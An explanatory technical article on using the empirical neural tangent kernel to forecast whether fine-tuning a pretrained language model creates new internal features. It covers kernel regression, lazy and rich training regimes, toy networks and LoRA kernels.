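# Using the empirical neural tangent kernel to forecast feature learning in fine-tuning

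## Background: fine-tuning, gradient features and the tangent kernel

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a new task, usually with little data, after a much larger round of training called pretraining. Language models are pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. This gives them a broad set of internal features, which are quantities that the network computes from its input and that its later layers can use. Fine-tuning may do little more than reweight these features, or it may also create new ones. Final accuracy alone is not enough to determine which of these happened, and predicting which will happen before training is even harder.

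The first case can be described with the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), a table of similarities between pairs of inputs. Each similarity is computed from the gradients that the two inputs produce at the pretrained weights. The kernel is called "empirical" because it is computed from an actual finite network rather than a theoretical limit. Solving the new task directly with this table, without fine-tuning, gives an estimate of what fine-tuning could achieve if those gradients never changed.

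### Standard and prompt-based fine-tuning

The main language-model experiments with the eNTK use RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns in pretraining to fill in blanked-out words. To fine-tune it in the standard way for a new task, such as labeling film reviews as positive or negative, one adds a classifier layer with random weights on top of the network's summary vector for the text, then trains everything together. For a two-class task on the large version of RoBERTa, the new layer has 2,048 parameters (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020, *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*), while a typical small training set might hold 32 examples.

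Prompt-based fine-tuning rewrites the task in a form the pretrained model can already attempt. For example, we add "It was" and a blank after the review "No reason to watch it." and compare the model's probabilities for two label words, "great" and "terrible", in the blank. The model has an output vector for each label word from pretraining, so the method adds no parameters. Training adjusts the existing weights until the correct label word has the higher probability.

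With 16 examples per class, Gao and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy from prompt-based fine-tuning on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, compared with 81.4% from standard fine-tuning. On SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, accuracy was 77.2% compared with 48.4%. Some changes to the prompt's wording matter more than others. Swapping the label words, so that "terrible" stands for a positive review, cut SST-2 accuracy to 83.2%, while using the unrelated words "cat" and "dog" as labels still gave 91.5%.

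The two methods also have different kernels, because the kernel is computed from gradients of the model's output and each method uses a different output. In the standard method, the output passes through a layer that was not pretrained.

### From one gradient step to a kernel

Write f(x;θ) for the network's output on input x when its parameters are θ. For the film reviews, f could be the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible". Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights. Close to θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

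f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x;θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The right-hand side is the linearized model. The vector ∇f(x;θ₀), called the gradient features of x, has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the output on x changes with that parameter. The angle brackets denote an inner product. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) stresses that the linearized model is linear in the parameters but generally not in the input. For a model like RoBERTa, it amounts to a linear classifier on a hundred million or more nonlinear features, all fixed by pretraining. This makes it a much stronger predictor than a model that is linear in the input.

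The kernel appears as soon as one takes a single training step. The derivation here follows Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, whose study of fourteen language tasks supplies much of the evidence on the subject. Take one training example x' and let χ be the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x';θ₀), and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

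θ₁ = θ₀ − ηχ∇f(x';θ₀)

Putting this into the linearized model shows what the step does to the output on any other input x:

f(x;θ₁) − f(x;θ₀) ≈ −ηχ⟨∇f(x;θ₀), ∇f(x';θ₀)⟩ = −ηχK(x,x')

The kernel is the inner product K(x,x') = ⟨∇f(x;θ₀), ∇f(x';θ₀)⟩, which measures how far a training step on x' moves the output on x. If the network scores a positive review too low, a training step on that review raises its score. The step also raises the scores of other reviews whose K with it is large and positive, and leaves those with K near zero about where they were.

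For N training examples, the values of K form an N×N matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this matrix depends on the examples, the current weights and how the network is parameterized, so two networks that compute the same function can have different kernels. With several classes, the output is a vector and each entry of the matrix becomes a small block. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and the kernel is different for Adam, which most people use for language models.

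### Solving a task with the kernel held fixed

Suppose the one-step formula held at every step of training, always with the same K. Each step would then add to the output some multiple of the similarities to one training example. However long training ran, the result would be the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Kernel regression finds the weights in that sum by solving a system of linear equations. For squared loss, with training inputs X and labels y, the solution is

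f̂(x) = f(x;θ₀) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f(X;θ₀))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last bracket lists the pretrained network's errors on the training examples. The inverse matrix turns those errors into one coefficient per example, accounting for the overlap between similar examples. K(x,X) then applies these coefficients to the new input x, weighting each one by the similarity between x and that training example. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive this predictor as the end point of gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps and a constant kernel. Stopping earlier adds a factor to the formula that reduces the correction. In practice, practitioners often add a small constant to the diagonal of K(X,X) to keep the coefficients from growing too large.

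The kernel fit is this predictor, judged on held-out examples. Computing it requires the gradients at θ₀ and the labels, and no fine-tuned model.

### Why the kernel stays constant in very wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, for networks that start from random Gaussian weights, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed formula as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. The formula depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training, so training the network is equivalent to solving the kernel regression.

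A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why. Golikov and colleagues write it as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢx)

with every weight aᵢ and wᵢ starting at a random value of order 1. Because of the factor in front, the gradient for each weight is of order 1/√n, so each weight moves less as the network widens. There are n neurons, however, and their small changes add up to a change in the output of order 1. The kernel is an average over neurons of quantities that depend on the individual weights, and since no individual weight moves much, neither does the average. The output learns while the features stand still.

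The argument depends heavily on the factor 1/√n. Practitioners usually omit it and scale down the initial output weights instead, which gives the same network at the start but different gradients. The output weights then start at order 1/√n and receive updates of order 1, and Golikov and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect the kernel to stay fixed, however wide the network. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes more generally that infinite width does not force the kernel to stay fixed, and that other infinite-width limits can outperform the fixed-kernel limit.

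### Why a pretrained network carries no such guarantee

The premises of Jacot's theorem fail for a pretrained language model. Training has changed its weights, so they are no longer the independent random draws that the proof averages over. Its width is also finite, about a thousand for the large RoBERTa. In a finite network, the kernel changes during training even from a random start. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that, in ReLU networks, the average first update to the kernel grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the change in ordinary image classifiers. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data, and within three or four passes it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. Neither result concerns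 fine-tuning, which starts from much better weights than random ones, but together they show that the kernel of a network of ordinary size does not stay fixed by default.

The kernel description has been proved for fine-tuning pretrained models under certain assumptions. Malladi and colleagues prove that it holds in the limit of infinite width if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that, with a suitable prompt, pretrained models would approach a perfect solution as their width grows, before any fine-tuning. A network that already has nearly the right answers needs only a slight adjustment. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) drops that assumption. It requires a large enough width and embedding dimension, a learning rate that shrinks as the network widens, and attention scores that are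 scaled down more than usual for transformers. The theorem guarantees that a large enough width exists, but not that a given model has reached it.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which pushes training toward the linearized model. Their use of a penalty suggests that fine-tuning cannot be assumed to stay close to the linearized model without one. A weaker kind of stability than a constant kernel may be more common. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

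So for any real model the question is empirical, and the early evidence was encouraging. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed the eNTK of image networks pretrained on ImageNet and used it to fit new tasks. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image task, the kernel fit had an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning and 14.0% for a linear classifier on the network's last layer. On Food-101, a food photograph dataset, the error rates were 21.3%, 15.3% and 33.7%, respectively. Gradient features at the pretrained weights evidently contain much of what fine-tuning needs. But we can't tell from error rates whether fine-tuning left those features unchanged.

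### Lazy training and feature learning

Researchers call training lazy when the network follows its own linearization from start to finish. Every smooth model does so for the first few steps; the surprise is when the two paths stay together until the end. Chizat and colleagues showed that width is only one way to get there. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way before the gradients have changed much, and for squared loss they give a condition that guarantees it:

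‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

The first factor is the error at the start, the second is the curvature of the network as a function of its weights, and the denominator is the squared size of its gradients. If a good prompt lets the pretrained model nearly solve the task, the first factor is small, which is one reason to expect lazy training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for laziness.

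In the opposite case, the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the kernel changes during training and adapts to the data. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear predictor in which each coefficient βᵢ is a difference of two squared weights, uᵢ² − vᵢ², and all the weights start at the same value α. The initial kernel gives every input coordinate the same strength, 8α². The product uᵢvᵢ stays constant under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, so the strength of coordinate i after training is 4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴).

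Suppose the task needs a coefficient of 1 on some coordinate. With α = 10, the strength of that coordinate starts at 800 and ends at about 800.01, which is lazy training. With α = 0.1, it starts at 0.08 and ends at about 4, a fiftyfold increase, while coordinates that the task does not use stay at 0.08, so the kernel has adapted to the task. When only a few of d coordinates matter, the lazy version needs on the order of d examples, whereas the rich version needs roughly the number of relevant coordinates times log d. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the general form of this advantage, which can be substantial when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task.

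The example also shows how loosely researchers use the phrase "feature learning". In the rich case the kernel changed fiftyfold, but the coordinate in question was already an input, and training only amplified it. Forecasting requires a stricter definition, in which a new internal feature is a task-relevant variable that the fine-tuned model represents and uses but the pretrained model did not. The kernel can change whether training amplifies an existing feature or creates a new one.

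When a pretrained network is fine-tuned, it can be lazy or rich, and it can also depend more or less on what it learned in pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) finds four regimes, one for each combination, in a model closely related to Woodworth's. It describes a general trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, although a small initial scale in the earlier layers lets the network do both. Heavy reuse of pretrained features therefore doesn't prove that the features stayed the same during fine-tuning.

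### Kernel behavior, and what a good fit proves

Malladi and colleagues adapt the idea of lazy training to an arbitrary starting point under the name kernel behavior. Fine-tuning shows kernel behavior if two conditions hold for any given input x:

- Linearization: at each step, the first-order Taylor expansion accounts for nearly all of the change in the network's output.
- Fixed features: the gradient ∇f(x;θ) stays approximately what it was at the pretrained weights.

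The first condition does not imply the second. With small enough steps, any smooth network satisfies linearization at every step, because each expansion starts from the current weights. The gradients can still change substantially over thousands of steps. All the steps share one kernel, the one at θ₀, only if the gradients also stay fixed.

If both conditions hold and the kernel is the right one for the optimizer, training the network is equivalent to solving the kernel regression, so the kernel fit must be close to the fine-tuned accuracy. A good fit is therefore necessary for kernel behavior but not sufficient, because it shows only that the pretrained gradient features can solve the task, and fine-tuning may reach the same accuracy in another way. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel consistently solved AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, yet fine-tuning with Adam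 did not show kernel behavior. They suspect that the best-performing learning rate was large enough to produce more complicated dynamics.

If the kernel does badly on a task and fine-tuning then does well, fine-tuning cannot have shown kernel behavior, because either the gradients changed or the linear approximation broke down. Before training, however, only the kernel's score is available, and a low score may simply mean that the task is hard for every method. Even a confirmed gap between the kernel and fine-tuning would not show what had changed inside the network. The question is whether a poor kernel fit, measured before any fine-tuning, can identify the tasks on which new internal features will form.

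## Why a poor kernel fit could signal new features

The case for treating a poor kernel fit as a sign of new features is short enough to write out in full:

1. The kernel fit uses only the gradient features present at θ₀.
2. Fine-tuning does better than the kernel fit on held-out examples.
3. So fine-tuning used something that those gradient features lacked.
4. So fine-tuning built a new internal feature.

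The opening premise is true by construction, but it leaves out that the fit also depends on the number of training examples, the ridge (the constant added to the diagonal of K(X,X)), and whether the kernel suits the optimizer. Any of these can make the fit poor even when the gradient features are good enough. Before training, a forecaster also has to guess how well fine-tuning will do.

It is also unclear whether a poor kernel fit means that the gradient features lack the variable that matters for the task or only that the variable has tiny gradients. A few-shot training set has far fewer examples than the model has gradient features, so the kernel matrix is generally invertible, and a kernel fit without a ridge can then match any training labels, even random ones. A poor fit therefore shows up only on held-out examples. Kernel regression matches the training labels with the smallest possible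 weights, so it relies more on features with large gradients. If the variable has tiny gradients, the regression fits the training labels using other features and then generalizes badly.

The last step is the weakest, because fine-tuning might have used something the pretrained gradients lacked without building anything new. For example, it might have amplified a feature the model already had.

### Three outcomes that share a name

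Researchers use "feature learning" for at least three different outcomes:

- The kernel changes, because the gradients of the output are different at the fine-tuned weights.
- Hidden representations change, so that the same input produces different activations inside the network.
- A new internal feature appears, in the strict sense of a variable that is new to the model.

A new internal feature requires a change in the hidden representations. In a finite network, a change in the last hidden layer's activations also changes the kernel at least a little, because the gradient for each output weight is the activation it multiplies. But the kernel can change without the hidden representations changing, and the representations can change without forming a new feature, so a poor kernel fit isn't enough to infer new features.

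### Two toy cases, and two variations

The smallest network that separates these outcomes is f(x) = uvx. It has one hidden unit, which computes ux, and one output weight v. Its gradient features are vx (for u) and ux (for v), so K(x,x') = (u² + v²)xx'. The table shows what happens with a single training example at x = 1, for four sets of starting weights. Kernel values are K(1,1).

| Start (u, v) | Target slope | Kernel fit, no ridge | Kernel fit, ridge 0.1 | Gradient descent | Kernel value, before → after |
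|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.86 | 4 | 2 → 8 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.175 | 1 | 0.02 → 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 → 2.24 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 |

Starting from u = v = 1, training reuses an existing feature. The pretrained model outputs x, which is 3 too low at the training point, and the kernel fit without a ridge adds exactly 3x. Gradient descent reaches the same slope of 4 by raising both weights to 2. The kernel goes from 2xx' to 8xx', a relative change of 3, which is above the cutoff of 2 that Malladi and colleagues use for calling features fixed. But the hidden unit has only gone from computing x to computing 2x, which is not a new feature. The two methods also change the weights by different amounts. The kernel fit raises each weight by 1.5 in the linearized model, but the same change in the real network would give u = v = 2.5 and a slope of 6.25.

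At u = v = 0.1 the feature is nearly absent. The pretrained slope is 0.01 and the kernel value is 0.02, so with a ridge of 0.1 the fit predicts

0.01 + 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1) × 0.99 ≈ 0.175

Gradient descent reaches a slope of 1, and the kernel value rises a hundredfold. The inference relies on this pattern, but the pattern disappears without the ridge, because the kernel then fits this case too. Limited training time has much the same effect as a ridge. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the linearized network has reached a slope of only about 0.10 by the time the real network reaches 0.99. Whether a new feature has formed depends partly on how one defines a feature. The hidden unit computed 0.1x from the start, so x could be recovered perfectly from its activations, but the network made almost no use of it.

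With u = 0 and v = 1, the hidden unit's activation starts at zero on every input, and gradient descent makes it nonzero. This is the clearest new internal feature of the four cases, but the kernel fit doesn't reveal it, because the gradient for u is vx, which is large even though the activation ux is zero. A network's gradient features can therefore include a variable that is missing from its activations.

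At u = v = 0 both gradients vanish, so neither the kernel nor gradient descent can do anything.

### Why good fits should go with unchanged features

The inference would be more convincing if good kernel fits reliably went with unchanged features. The best theoretical support for this link is a theorem by Malladi and colleagues about natural tasks, which pretrained models would come to solve perfectly as they get wider. Formally, χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, must tend to zero for every example as width grows. For the usual cross-entropy loss, χ for the correct class is the model's probability for that class minus 1, so it tends to zero only if the model becomes certain of the right answer.

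Gradient steps are proportional to χ, so when χ is small the weights and the gradients barely change. To keep the claim from being empty, the formal definition of linearization divides both sides by the largest χ at the start, since otherwise both would go to zero. The theorem, which covers prompt-based fine-tuning in the infinite-width limit, also needs some further assumptions:

- The network's computation has the form of a Tensor Program, a sequence of matrix products, coordinatewise nonlinearities and averages whose infinite-width behavior mathematicians can calculate. This includes transformers, but not those that share weights between their input and output embeddings.
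- Pretraining began from random Gaussian weights, and the number of fine-tuning steps stays fixed as the width grows.
- Hidden activations have a typical size that neither vanishes nor grows with width at the start, and they do not blow up during training. The output stays bounded as well.
- Training is able to change the output by an amount that does not vanish with width.
- The activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, and the loss has a bounded second derivative.
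- For the sign-based approximation to Adam, the fine-tuning learning rate is smaller than the pretraining rate by a factor of about the largest χ.

Nobody can check directly whether a task is natural, because the definition concerns infinitely wide models. A rough test is to compare χ in two models of different widths. Malladi and colleagues did this for nine tasks with the base and large versions of RoBERTa, which have widths of 768 and 1,024. From the base to the large model, the average χ fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. The large model is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it gives little sign that χ approaches zero as width grows. On Subj, a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, χ rose from 0.43 to 0.46, yet fine-tuning still showed kernel behavior. Naturalness may therefore explain some of the good fits,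 but it can't explain all of them.

The theorem is also less useful for forecasting than its converse would be. It shows that naturalness implies kernel behavior, so when kernel behavior fails, we can conclude only that at least one assumption was false. Malladi and colleagues conjecture that the tasks their kernel could not solve had unsuitable prompts, which forced the model to adapt more during fine-tuning. This seems plausible, but more adaptation doesn't necessarily mean new features. A model that has to learn which label word goes with which class might adapt a great deal without having anything new to represent.

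### A feature that the gradients cannot supply

There is at least one setting in which the inference works as intended. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the network

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), i = 1, …, m+1

where σ(z) = max(0, z) and the inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The target is a sum of m+1 such neurons with directions w₁\*, …, wₘ₊₁\* and output weights of 1. Pretraining has already found the first m directions. The network also has one spare neuron, which points in a random direction w̆ and has a tiny length α. Fine-tuning has to turn this neuron toward the missing direction wₘ₊₁\*.

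The calculation that follows is not from Boursier and Flammarion. It applies the definition of gradient features to their network, with the output weights set to 1 for the m learned neurons and 0 for the spare one. The derivatives are

∂f/∂aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x) and ∂f/∂wᵢ = aᵢ·1[wᵢ·x > 0]·x

where the bracket is a gate that equals 1 when neuron i is active and 0 otherwise. At the pretrained weights, the gradient features are therefore the outputs of the m learned neurons, m copies of the input x that their gates switch on and off, and the spare neuron's faint output ασ(w̆·x). The pretrained model already supplies the first m terms of the target. What remains for the kernel to fit is σ(v·x), writing v for the missing direction wₘ₊₁\*, and this splits into two halves:

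σ(v·x) = ½ v·x + ½ |v·x|

The gated copies can approximate the linear half. About half of the m gates are open on any input, so averaging the copies and projecting onto v gives roughly ½ v·x. If the directions are orthonormal, the mean squared error of this approximation is 1/(4m).

The other half has a bend where v·x = 0, and none of the m gates switches there. The gated copies do contain v·x, but the gates are unrelated to its sign, so no combination of them can produce |v·x|. The best the learned neurons can do is to approximate its average value, √(2/π). This leaves

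½(|v·x| − √(2/π))

with a mean square of ¼(1 − 2/π), or about 0.09. Leaving out the new neuron altogether would give an error of 0.5. So even with unlimited data and no ridge, the kernel fit misses about 18% of the new neuron's contribution. The spare neuron's output barely helps, since a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to v. Giving the spare neuron a nonzero output weight would add one more gated copy of x, with a random gate, and the improvement would be of order 1/d.

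Unlike the kernel, gradient descent can move a gate. Once the spare neuron's weight vector points along v, its gate switches exactly where the target bends. This is a new internal feature under the strict definition, so the kernel's poor fit correctly indicated that a feature was missing.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens under two-timescale training, in which the output weights learn infinitely faster than the hidden ones and so are always optimal for the current hidden weights. Each neuron then keeps its length and changes only its direction, at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length. The theorem covers the limit as α goes to zero, where the spare neuron turns so much faster than the others that they effectively stand still. If the m+1 directions are orthonormal, m is large enough and d is at least of order m², then on the order of d training examples are enough,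 with high probability, for the spare neuron to converge to the missing direction. This number does not depend on m, whereas learning all m+1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples. The condition on d keeps the random starting direction away from bad local minima.

Their experiments show that how well a network acquires a missing feature depends on the training method as well as on what is missing, which complicates forecasting. They fine-tuned the same pretrained network in several ways, with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, so every run began from the same gradient features. Training only the output weights left the test loss at a plateau, as expected. Two-timescale training and a penalty for moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values both did much better. Full fine-tuning with one learning rate for all layers brought the training loss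 nearly to zero, but it damaged the pretrained features and did worse on test data. Each input has about 10,000 gated entries in this setup, more than twice the number of examples, so a kernel fit without a ridge could match every training label even with a feature missing, and only held-out error would reveal the problem.

Boursier and Flammarion say that earlier kernel analyses of fine-tuning, including that of Malladi and colleagues, do not capture the learning of new features. They are right, and the kernel is a useful baseline here because it leaves out that kind of learning.

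### When a missing feature stays missing

In another simplified model, fine-tuning never recovers an absent feature. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer linear network that trains on three tasks in turn: pretraining, post-training to acquire some capability, and later fine-tuning on something else. The tasks share the same singular vectors but differ in their singular values, which play the role of features. Some features have the same value in every task, and some have values that differ between tasks. Only the post-training data activates the remaining features, which the paper calls "specialized".

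Ordinary pretraining cannot learn the specialized features, because its inputs do not vary in those directions. Post-training cannot learn them either, because a feature whose singular value is zero when post-training begins stays at zero. Post-training still lowers the loss by distorting the features on which the tasks disagree, but later fine-tuning overwrites these features. Mixing a fraction α of the post-training data into pretraining gives a specialized feature of strength β an effective strength of αβ. If this is large enough, the network learns the feature early and can use it afterward.

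The toy network with u = v = 0 behaves the same way. The kernel scores badly on the part of the task that needs the missing feature, but gradient descent does no better, so a forecast of new features based on the kernel's low score would be a false alarm.

Boursier and Flammarion's spare neuron is tiny but not zero, which is enough to explain why the two theories reach opposite conclusions. In the toy network with equal weights, even a tiny nonzero starting slope lets gradient descent learn the feature, and the time it takes to reach half the target slope grows only logarithmically as the starting slope shrinks. Starting from one millionth takes about three times as long as starting from one hundredth. In a real network, an "absent" feature probably has some small weight, and whether fine-tuning finds it may depend on the length of training and the learning rate.

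Feng and colleagues also trained language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In the smaller model, mixing a music corpus into pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after post-training. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with early exposure to music retained more of what they had learned about it. These results are consistent with the theory, but they are loss measurements and don't show specialized features directly. They do show that two models can reach the same performance in different ways, which is a problem for any argument that infers internal features from accuracy.

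### How pretraining decides what is faint

If so much depends on whether a feature is strong, faint or gone, the next question is what sets its strength. Anguita and colleagues give an exact answer for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own small set of weights. Suppose pretraining gave coordinate i the coefficient bᵢ, and fine-tuning starts with the output weights reset to zero. Differentiating the network at that point gives the strength of the coordinate in the kernel, and the same expression controls the bias of fine-tuning in their theorem:

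2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (bᵢ/c)²))

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and λ, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive when the first layer starts out larger than the second.

When λ = 0 and c = 0.001, a coordinate that pretraining used (bᵢ = 1) has a strength of about 2, and one that it ignored has a strength of about 0.004. The ignored coordinate is 500 times weaker, much as in the near-absent toy case, so a regularized kernel fit would miss it, but gradient descent could still amplify it. When c = 10, the strengths are 40.1 and 40, so pretraining has barely changed the kernel, and fine-tuning is lazy. A low kernel score in this second network would come from too few examples, and fine-tuning would do about equally badly. A low kernel score alone therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning will learn new features.

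The theory also quantifies the trade-off between reusing pretrained features and learning sparsely. Anguita and colleagues describe the bias of fine-tuning as a penalty on each coefficient and measure two exponents. The first describes how fast the penalty grows with the coefficient itself, and ranges from 1 (a bias toward using few coordinates) to 2 (lazy training). The second describes how the penalty depends on the pretrained coefficient, and ranges from 0 (not at all) to −1 (inversely proportional). Their sum always lies between 1 and 2, so a network that relies fully on pretraining must be lazy. Intermediate values are possible, and a negative λ moves the network away from the lazy end.

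Anguita and colleagues tested some of this on a ResNet, an image network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned on the other two. Scaling down the early layers before pretraining improved generalization after fine-tuning. The last layer's representations changed by losing dimensions, and the remaining dimensions were mostly shared with the pretrained network. Anguita and colleagues count this as rich learning, and by the usual definition it is, but fine-tuning changed the hidden representations without adding a new feature.

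The overlap between the old task and the new one matters as much as scale. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, pretrain a very wide linear network on one direction in input space, freeze the resulting kernel and use it to fit a second direction. With plentiful data, pretraining strengthens the kernel along the source direction and leaves the other directions unchanged. In one case worked from their formula, pretraining doubles the kernel's strength along the source direction, and there are half as many target examples as input dimensions. The test loss without pretraining is 0.5. Pretraining lowers it to 0.22 when the target is identical to the source, but leaves it at 0.5 when the two don't overlap, though more target examples would still reduce that loss.

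With extremely rich pretraining, by contrast, the kernel collapses onto the source direction alone, and the test loss becomes 1 − s², where s is the overlap between the source and target directions. With an overlap of 0.8, the loss is 0.36, no matter how many target examples there are. This suggests that checking whether the kernel fit keeps improving as the training set grows could distinguish faint features from missing ones before any fine-tuning. The results of Lauditi and colleagues are for linear networks and unstructured inputs, so for language models this is a hypothesis to test.

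### Can lazy training learn features at all?

The argument so far assumes that training which follows the kernel learns no features, an assumption some people dispute. The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* presents the standard view. In a very wide network, individual neurons barely change during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist in the random starting weights, which is very unlikely. Training on one task also gives almost no help with the next, because the kernel stays the same.

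St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi object in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) that small changes in individual neurons can add up. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The total movement was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000, though no single neuron moved more than about 0.1 on average over inputs. They also prove that the inner product between the hidden activations of two inputs changes during training, even in the infinite-width limit.

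The experiment provides weaker support than it appears to, because the largest change in a single neuron also rose with width, from 0.096 to 0.138. The theory describes changes that shrink with width, which these two widths do not yet show. The theorem is compatible with a constant kernel because it concerns a sum over neurons, while the kernel depends on an average. As the network widens, the effect of a fixed-size change in the sum on the average shrinks toward zero.

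A commenter on the forum post made a similar objection, that useful features may be linear combinations of neurons. The post's author conceded that some combinations change substantially but argued that most do not. We can identify the ones that change from the equations St-Arnaud and colleagues use. In a network with a single output, lazy training shifts the last hidden layer along the vector of output weights, so what the layer gains is essentially the network's own updated answer.

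Much of this dispute concerns networks that start from random weights. A pretrained network may already have the car detector, and the kernel can then make full use of it. Lazy fine-tuning still can't add a new detector, but it can make the label much easier to read from hidden activations. Anyone who checks a forecast by training a small classifier on those activations could mistake the network's answer for a new feature.

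## Computing the kernel at the pretrained weights

A kernel describes one way of fine-tuning a model, and changing the prompt, optimizer or set of trainable weights changes the kernel. To forecast a fine-tuning run from a kernel fit, one therefore has to decide how the run will work before computing the matching kernel. The computation is simple, but it can need an enormous amount of memory.

### The output and the prompt

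In prompt-based fine-tuning, the natural output to differentiate is the logits of the label words, which are the raw scores for "great" and "terrible" before the model converts them into probabilities. Probabilities would be a poor choice because their gradients depend on their current values, so they change as soon as the model becomes more confident, even if the gradients of the logits stay fixed. With logits, the conversion to probabilities is part of χ, the derivative of the loss, which is not in the kernel.

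With two classes, if the loss compares only the two label words, it depends on their logits only through the difference. Every training step then follows the gradient of that difference, so a kernel with this single output, N×N for N training examples, loses no information. With C classes, Malladi and colleagues treat each logit as a separate output, so the kernel has CN rows and the regression can use relationships between the logits.

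Standard fine-tuning also requires a decision about the new classifier layer. Suppose this layer is a matrix V that acts on the network's last hidden vector h(x). Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the kernel into two parts:

K(x,x') = V K_h(x,x') Vᵀ + ⟨h(x), h(x')⟩ I

Here K_h is the kernel of the hidden vector and I is the identity matrix. The second part is the kernel of a linear classifier on the hidden vectors. The earlier layers can contribute only through the first part, which depends on V. A random V therefore makes the kernel partly random, and a V of zeros removes the first part. Malladi and colleagues instead start from a classifier already trained with the rest of the network frozen. They reason that lazy training ends close to where it began, and that the final classifier is probably closer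 to this one than to a random one.

The prompt is part of the input, so changing its wording changes every gradient. The kernel and the fine-tuning run have to use the same prompt and label words, or a difference in accuracy could come from the prompt alone.

### The trainable parameters, and why LoRA changes the kernel so little

The kernel is a sum over parameters, so it splits into one term per layer. The sum excludes layers that will be frozen during fine-tuning and weights each remaining layer's term in proportion to its learning rate.

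Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models by training relatively few parameters, may have a kernel similar to that of full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes h = Wu + BAu from its input u. The inner dimension of BA is the rank, r. B starts at zero, A starts with random Gaussian entries, and training changes only these two matrices.

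Let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to h. If training changed W directly, the gradient for W would be the outer product of g and u, and this layer would add ⟨g,g'⟩⟨u,u'⟩ to the kernel. Under LoRA, the gradient for A is zero at the start because B is zero, and the gradient for B is the outer product of g and Au. The layer's term becomes ⟨g,g'⟩⟨Au,Au'⟩.

The only difference is that u passes through the random matrix A first. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random matrix with enough rows and the right scaling nearly preserves inner products. Malladi and colleagues use this to bound the probability that any of the N² entries is wrong by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible entry:

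4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4)

This bound is much too weak to cover LoRA at the ranks people use. For 384 examples, keeping every error below 10% with 95% probability would take a rank of about 7,200, while the hidden vectors of RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-parameter model in these experiments, have only 768 entries. At rank 8, which the experiments used, the inner products in a single layer have a typical error of 35% to 50%, relative to the lengths of the vectors.

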